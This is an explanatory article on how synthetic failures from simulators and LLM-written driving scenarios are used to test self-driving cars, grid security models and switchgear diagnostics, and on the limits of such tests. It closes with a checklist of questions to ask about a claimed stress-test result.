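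An unusual scene, such as an elephant on the road, tests whether the software can recognise and avoid something unfamiliar, but it doesn't show a model how a collision unfolds. For that, the model needs examples of collisions or a simulator that calculates them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* proposes a model that can predict both safe and dangerous outcomes without favouring either. The researchers tried it on a research van with staged pedestrian crossings, which provide real sensor data from dangerous-looking situations under controlled conditions.

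### Language models as scenario writers

A language model can draw on what people have written about accidents to write a scenario as a program, and a conventional simulator then calculates what happens. For example, *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns crash records into programs in an extended version of Scenic, a language for describing scenarios. A Scenic program can give ranges instead of fixed values, so one crash record yields many variations with different speeds and distances.

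Earlier attempts often produced programs that did not run or contradictory scenes. One remedy is to have conventional software check the language model's work. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), the language model drafts a formal description of who does what and when. Other software checks the draft, computes the vehicles' paths and checks whether the result matches the description. Independent checks found 203 of the 204 accepted scenarios valid. The method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that the public data could represent.

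The software first plans the dangerous move and then the response of the car under test. When the researchers removed this order, 41% of the scenarios in which a vehicle cut in ended in a collision with a test car that had not reacted, and such collisions cannot be used to measure how well the car reacts.

A high collision rate can therefore be misleading. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a "student" language model writes scenarios, a simulator runs them, and a more capable "teacher" model gives advice when the student stops making progress. On average, about 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision, a higher rate than the other methods tested. But the system was designed to cause as many collisions as possible, as early as possible, and the rate alone doesn't show how many of them a good driver could have avoided. *SaFeR* (2026) compared scenario generators and found that the one with the highest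 collision rate produced mostly unavoidable collisions.

Even realistic and avoidable failures may not be the ones a controller needs to practise. *SPHINX* (2026) points out that a varied set of driving scenes can still miss the weakness of the particular policy under test. Training on generated scenarios has still worked in some cases. The scenarios with formal descriptions caused avoidable failures in learned driving policies, and further training on them lowered one policy's failure rate. The size of the improvement depended on one setting in the description, the time gap between vehicles.

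For the town, a language model could read old incident reports and write a scenario in which a storm trips one line and customers then switch on electric heaters. The grid simulator would calculate the flows, so a mistake in the language model's physics would do little harm. Leaving out a type of failure would be more serious. For instance, the model would have found no blackout like the Iberian one in European incident reports from before April 2025.

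## How well synthetic failures stand in for real ones

Synthetic failures can mislead in four ways. The simulator may calculate the wrong outcome, the simulated fault may affect measurements differently from a real one, failures may be far more common in the test than in operation, or the test may omit a kind of failure. A test that avoids one of these problems may still have the others.

### Repeating simulated drives on a test track

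The most direct way to check a simulator is to repeat some of its tests with real equipment. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this with a self-driving car at a test site in California in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They built a detailed virtual copy of the site and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The cases differed in when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated cases, 2% were unsafe.

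The researchers then chose seven cases and ran each several times with a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo. The pedestrian was a dummy that a motor pulled across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| comfortably safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

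The simulator was useful for deciding what to test, since 5 of the 8 runs where it predicted danger were unsafe, compared with 1 of the 15 where it didn't. But with only eight runs, even if all were independent, the true share of simulated failures that recur on the track could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

The single failure among the "safe" runs matters because the simulator classified nearly all cases as safe. If the track results applied to all 1,294 cases, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures would also fail on the track, as would about 85 of the 1,268 cases classified as safe. The 85 is surely too high, because Fremont and colleagues deliberately took most of their safe runs from cases close to failure. But even if only 1 in 78 safe cases failed on the track, the simulator would miss as many real failures as it found.

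The distances also varied a lot. In the "safe" case that failed, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, while the real one came within 1.94 metres in one run and stayed more than 5.7 metres away in two others. Some of this variation arose because a person on the track started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown.

To separate the simulator's errors from the track's, Fremont and colleagues took the actual timings from four track runs and simulated each run five more times. The real and simulated paths differed by about 1 on average, and by 5 to 11 at their worst points, on a scale that treats a metre and a second as equal. The simulated car turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't model a slight uphill slope precisely. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed, by 1 to 4 at the worst point.

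If such errors had known limits, a simulation could guarantee that the real car would be safe. For example, if the real car never strayed more than 1 metre from its simulated path, a simulated run with more than 1 metre to spare would be safe in reality, as long as the pedestrian moved as simulated. But the safest of the seven cases had only 3.45 metres to spare, less than the smallest of the worst-point errors. Fremont and colleagues therefore conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

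A real failure can also have a different cause from the simulated one. In four of the six unsafe track runs, Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision happened after Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The crash-rate test of Autoware could not have produced that collision because it gave the software everyone's exact position.

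Engineers can't repeat a simulated blackout on a live grid, so they compare the simulator with recorded disturbances. The match can be disappointingly poor, as it was for the static models of the Iberian blackout. Engineers can also miss something the simulator leaves out, such as the traffic alerts in the ACAS X simulations, if the recorded events didn't depend on it.

### Simulated faults in a high-voltage switch

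A diagnostic model identifies a fault by its *signature*, the pattern it leaves in the measurements. A simulator may correctly predict that a worn machine will jam but get the signature wrong, and a model trained on that signature may not identify the real fault.

Kahlen, Muhlbeier and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data*, studied this problem on a pantograph disconnector, a switch with a folding arm that rises to touch an overhead conductor. Lowering the arm leaves a visible gap, so that crews can work safely on the equipment beyond it. A disconnector has a major failure only about once in 345 years, so the researchers had no recordings of faults. They produced synthetic ones from the current drawn by the motor that raises the arm:

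1. They recorded 61 healthy operations of a 245 kV disconnector and fitted an electromechanical model to them. This gave an average and a standard deviation for each parameter, such as the friction in the motor.
2. They simulated healthy operation by drawing parameters from these distributions.
3. They simulated seven kinds of fault by moving a parameter 5 to 25 standard deviations from its average. The faults included stiff joints, a change in the arm's elasticity and damaged motor windings.
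4. They labelled a simulation "fault" if the parameter was beyond a cutoff, which was 15 standard deviations in the version that worked best.
5. They trained many diagnostic systems on 20,000 simulations.

The simulated healthy signals were mostly close to the real ones, deviating by about 6% on average across the features compared. But the simulated current lacked the distinct peak that the real current has while the arm rises. The upper end of the simulated range for the time of that peak was 32% too high.

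For a test on real equipment, the researchers hung weights of 4.5 to 22.6 kg on the arm and made seven recordings. The neural network with the highest score on synthetic data labelled all seven "normal". Another network raised an alarm for all four recordings with at least 18.1 kg, and a third did so for all six with at least 13.6 kg.

Kahlen and colleagues take this as evidence that models trained on synthetic faults can work on real equipment. The result is encouraging, but they chose the two successful networks because their answers to these same seven recordings looked plausible, so the recordings are not an independent test of those two. The results for the whole group are more informative. Of the neural networks trained with the same cutoff, 65.7% raised more alarms as the weight increased, 15.0% never raised one, and 19.3% raised alarms with no sensible relation to the weight. Systems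 based on fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp thresholds with gradual ones, responded sensibly in 92.2% of cases, although the best of them had scored lower than the best neural networks on the synthetic data. An engineer who chose by synthetic score alone would have picked the wrong network, and perhaps the wrong type of model.

The added weight stands in for ice on the arm, badly corroded joints or a damaged spring, but these faults may not produce the same signature as a weight. A weight resists the arm on the way up and helps it on the way down, whereas a corroded joint resists it both ways. Ice forms in freezing weather, but the healthy recordings were made between 4 and 9 °C, so the networks had no examples of a healthy motor below freezing. No one established how much weight would make the disconnector fail, so a network that did not flag 4.5 kg may have been correct.

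Engineers can reduce this problem by comparing real and synthetic signals feature by feature before training, as Kahlen and colleagues did. Engineers also need recordings of real or staged faults that they don't use to choose the model. Seven recordings are too few for both purposes.

### When half the test cases are failures

Suppose the labelling model catches 99% of insecure operating points and raises a false alarm at 1% of secure ones. The rarer insecure points are, the less an operator can trust the model's alarms, because a larger share of them will be false.

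| | Half the points are insecure | 1 in 10,000 is insecure |
|---|---|---|
| insecure points | 500,000 | 100 |
| caught | 495,000 | 99 |
| false alarms | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| share of alarms that are real | 99% | about 1% |

An operator who consulted the model every five minutes would get about three alarms a day, and only about one every five weeks would be real. The model is the same in both columns, but a developer who tested it only on balanced data could truthfully report that 99% of its alarms were correct.

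The probabilities that a model gives need the same adjustment. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a failure are the product of two things, the odds before looking at the measurements and the strength of the evidence in them. A model trained on synthetic data has learned the first of these from the training set. If *t* is the share of failures in the training data and *r* is their share in real operation, the corrected odds are

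real odds = model's odds × [*r* / (1 − *r*)] / [*t* / (1 − *t*)].

With balanced training data, *t* is one half and the divisor is 1, so for 1 failure in 10,000 the formula just divides the odds by 9,999, as before. If 20% of the training points were insecure, the divisor is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A model probability of 90% means odds of 9. Dividing by 0.25 gives 36, and dividing that by 9,999 gives a probability of about 0.4%.

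The correction calibrates the model's probabilities but adds no information, so the model still fails to separate the same secure and insecure points. For half of its alarms to be real, the model would have to reduce its false alarms from 1% to 0.01% of secure points while still catching 99% of insecure ones. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 secure test points with no false alarms, but a balanced test with 2,000 points contains only 1,000 secure ones.

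The correction also requires knowing *r*, which can't be learned from a clean log and changes with conditions. If 1 point in 1,000 is insecure during a storm, about 9% of the alarms will be real instead of 1%.

A model's score also depends on the mix of failures in the test data. Mantha and colleagues present balanced data as a way to avoid bias, and balance does help a model learn rare types of fault. Their combinations of settings include each type of short circuit equally often, but on real lines a short circuit between one wire and the ground is much more common than one involving all three wires. Suppose a model catches every three-wire fault but only 80% of single-wire faults. It would score 90% on an equal mix of the two, and 82% if nine faults in ten involved a single wire. Reporting a score for each type and weighting it by that type's real frequency corrects for this. The same correction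 applies to the test points' distance from the security boundary, which strongly affected the decision trees' scores.

### Failures that nobody thought to simulate

No weighting can correct for a kind of failure that the test leaves out. Kahlen and colleagues say their method can simulate only faults that correspond to a parameter of their electromechanical model, not drastic faults that completely change how the equipment behaves. They list worn or corroded contacts among the main ways disconnectors fail, but contact wear is not one of their seven simulated faults.

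A model can sometimes recognise a fault that was not on the list. Most of the systems responded sensibly to the added weight, which was also not on the list. But the network with the best synthetic score did not, and an engineer could not have foreseen that from the synthetic data.

The problem is harder to notice when the model and its test rely on the same assumption. Suppose the town consumes 110 MW, with 20 MW coming from rooftop solar panels and 90 MW from the two lines. An engineer builds a simulator on the assumption that the panels keep running when a line trips. The simulator calculates that the remaining line would carry 90 MW and labels the point "secure". In reality, the disturbance switches the panels off, so the line has to carry 110 MW, 10% over its limit.

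If an engineer trains a labelling model on a simulator's labels and tests it on new points from the same simulator, the model could score 100% and still be wrong about every case the simulator mislabels. More test points would not reveal the error, because their labels contain it too. Synthetic failures also reflect assumptions about how often events occur. For example, η-learning generated milder or more severe rainfall depending on the distribution it was given.

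### Checks from outside the simulator

Engineers can use evidence that does not depend on the simulator to look for a shared mistake. Such evidence comes from several sources, each with its own gaps.

Real incidents are the most obvious test of a model trained on synthetic failures. A team can keep some whole incidents out of all training and tuning and use them only for a final test, just as forecasters of power cuts have to hold out whole storms. The test will be small, so a model that catches all ten held-out incidents could still miss about a quarter of such incidents in use. The ten also come from a log that lacks the failures safe operation prevented. Once the team changes the model in response to the result, the incidents are no longer a fresh test.

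A second simulator, written by other people, can expose errors in the first wherever the two disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, because they may share an error. Suppose each simulator has a 10% chance of leaving out a certain mechanism. If the omissions were independent, both would leave it out 1% of the time. If one team's omission made the other's 50% likely, because both learned from the same textbooks or used the same network data, both would leave it out 5% of the time. If both simulators take a line's limit from the same faulty database, comparing them will not reveal the error.

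Hardware tests replace some of a simulation's assumptions with real equipment, but they are slow. Setting up the pedestrian test took about eight people half a day, and the roughly 25 runs took another half day. At that pace, repeating all 1,294 simulated cases once would take about five weeks of full-time driving. Hardware tests are also limited to what is safe and affordable. The track limited cars to less than 30 mph, and the pedestrian was a dummy that could only move in a straight line.

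Monitoring after deployment is the only one of these checks that can catch a mechanism nobody had imagined, because it doesn't need a list of mechanisms to test for. But the failure or near miss has to happen first. Monitoring also produces another operational log, subject to the same filters as the others. If operators override the labelling model whenever it looks wrong, the log will show few bad consequences, so the monitoring has to record the overrides too.

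### Extreme-weather studies for North American grids

Regulators already require simulations of some emergencies. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* (TPL-008-1) obliges grid planners in North America to study extreme heat and cold at least once every five years. The planners in each zone agree on one hot and one cold event from at least 40 years of temperature records. They then simulate the future grid in that weather, adjusting demand, generation and equipment capacity for the temperature. They examine what happens when the grid loses a single component, or two circuits that share a tower.

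If the simulated grid exceeds its limits in the extreme weather, either intact or after losing one component, the planners must write a plan to correct the problem. If losing two circuits on one tower could cause a cascade, they only have to evaluate and document possible actions. The same weaker requirement applies to their *sensitivity cases*, in which they change demand, generation or the power flowing between areas to see how much the result depends on their assumptions.

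Past weather is a reasonable starting point for such scenarios. Operators can't prevent a heat wave, so the temperature record doesn't have the gaps that safe operation leaves in a grid's log. However, the standard doesn't require very severe weather. An event qualifies if its three-day average of daily highs or lows is among the 20 most extreme in the record. If those 20 are separate events, the mildest permitted choice is weather that occurs about once every two years.

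The record also describes the past climate. NERC based its library of events on 43 years of weather. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, approved the standard in February 2025 and expects NERC to add projections of future weather (FERC, 2025).

Most of the standard does not apply yet, according to the timetable in *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025), a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT. The requirement to assign responsibilities took effect on 1 April 2026. The rules on choosing events and building the simulated cases follow in April 2028, and those on running the studies and correcting problems in April 2030. ERCOT plans to finish its first study by December 2029.

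### Simulation in the UN rules for driverless cars

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules for automated driving that focus on whether a manufacturer's evidence can be trusted. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet credibility criteria. They must also have an audited safety management system, and monitor and report on their vehicles' performance after deployment. An earlier draft, described by Connected Automated Driving, also required evidence that track and road tests were credible, which is sensible given how much the track tests with the dummy varied from run to run.

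The rules contain few fixed tests. According to a UN session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely less on pass/fail criteria than on safety management, monitoring and the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers then have no fixed list of scenarios to prepare for, but their own simulations carry more weight.

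GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises two proposals from the drafting process. An amendment from June would require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's purpose and limitations. A proposal from April covers the tests that an assessor runs to confirm the manufacturer's claims. The assessor may consider the manufacturer's description of the system and the claims in its safety case when choosing scenarios, and may run the tests virtually. An assessor who relied heavily on those documents could repeat the manufacturer's omissions.

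As of early December 2026, the rules are not yet in force. There are two versions because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Members of a 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, but the United States, Canada and China belong to a 1998 agreement that has no such arrangement. The United Nations (2026) received the 1958 version, draft Regulation 185, on 28 July and gave countries six months to object. A UN official quoted by CTV News expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

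The European Commission's rules for automated driving already include criteria for assessing results from virtual tests. Discussion continues on whether simulation may replace physical tests in other UN vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues.

### Questions to ask about a stress test

Suppose a company tells a grid operator that its labelling model "catches 99% of insecure states in simulation". The operator could ask:

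1. What counts as insecure? A model tested only on damping may never have had to recognise an overloaded line.
2. How many separate failures were there? A thousand variations on one storm are weaker evidence than a hundred unrelated failures.
3. Did the training data and the test data come from the same simulator? If so, the 99% measures how well the model copies that simulator.
4. Which simulated results has anyone compared with real equipment or a recorded event, and did the comparison include cases that the simulator called safe?
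5. Did the developers look at the test results before choosing the final model? If they did, the model needs a new test.
6. What is the false alarm rate, and what share of alarms would be real at the grid's own base rate?
7. How close were the test points to the security boundary, and what was the score for the closest ones?
8. Which failures did the test leave out? The answer should include cases that the developers discarded because the simulator could not solve them.
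9. What has changed since the test? New solar plants, new relay settings or a new version of the model could each make the result out of date.
10. After installation, who will compare the model's labels with what happens on the grid, and what result would make the operator stop using it?
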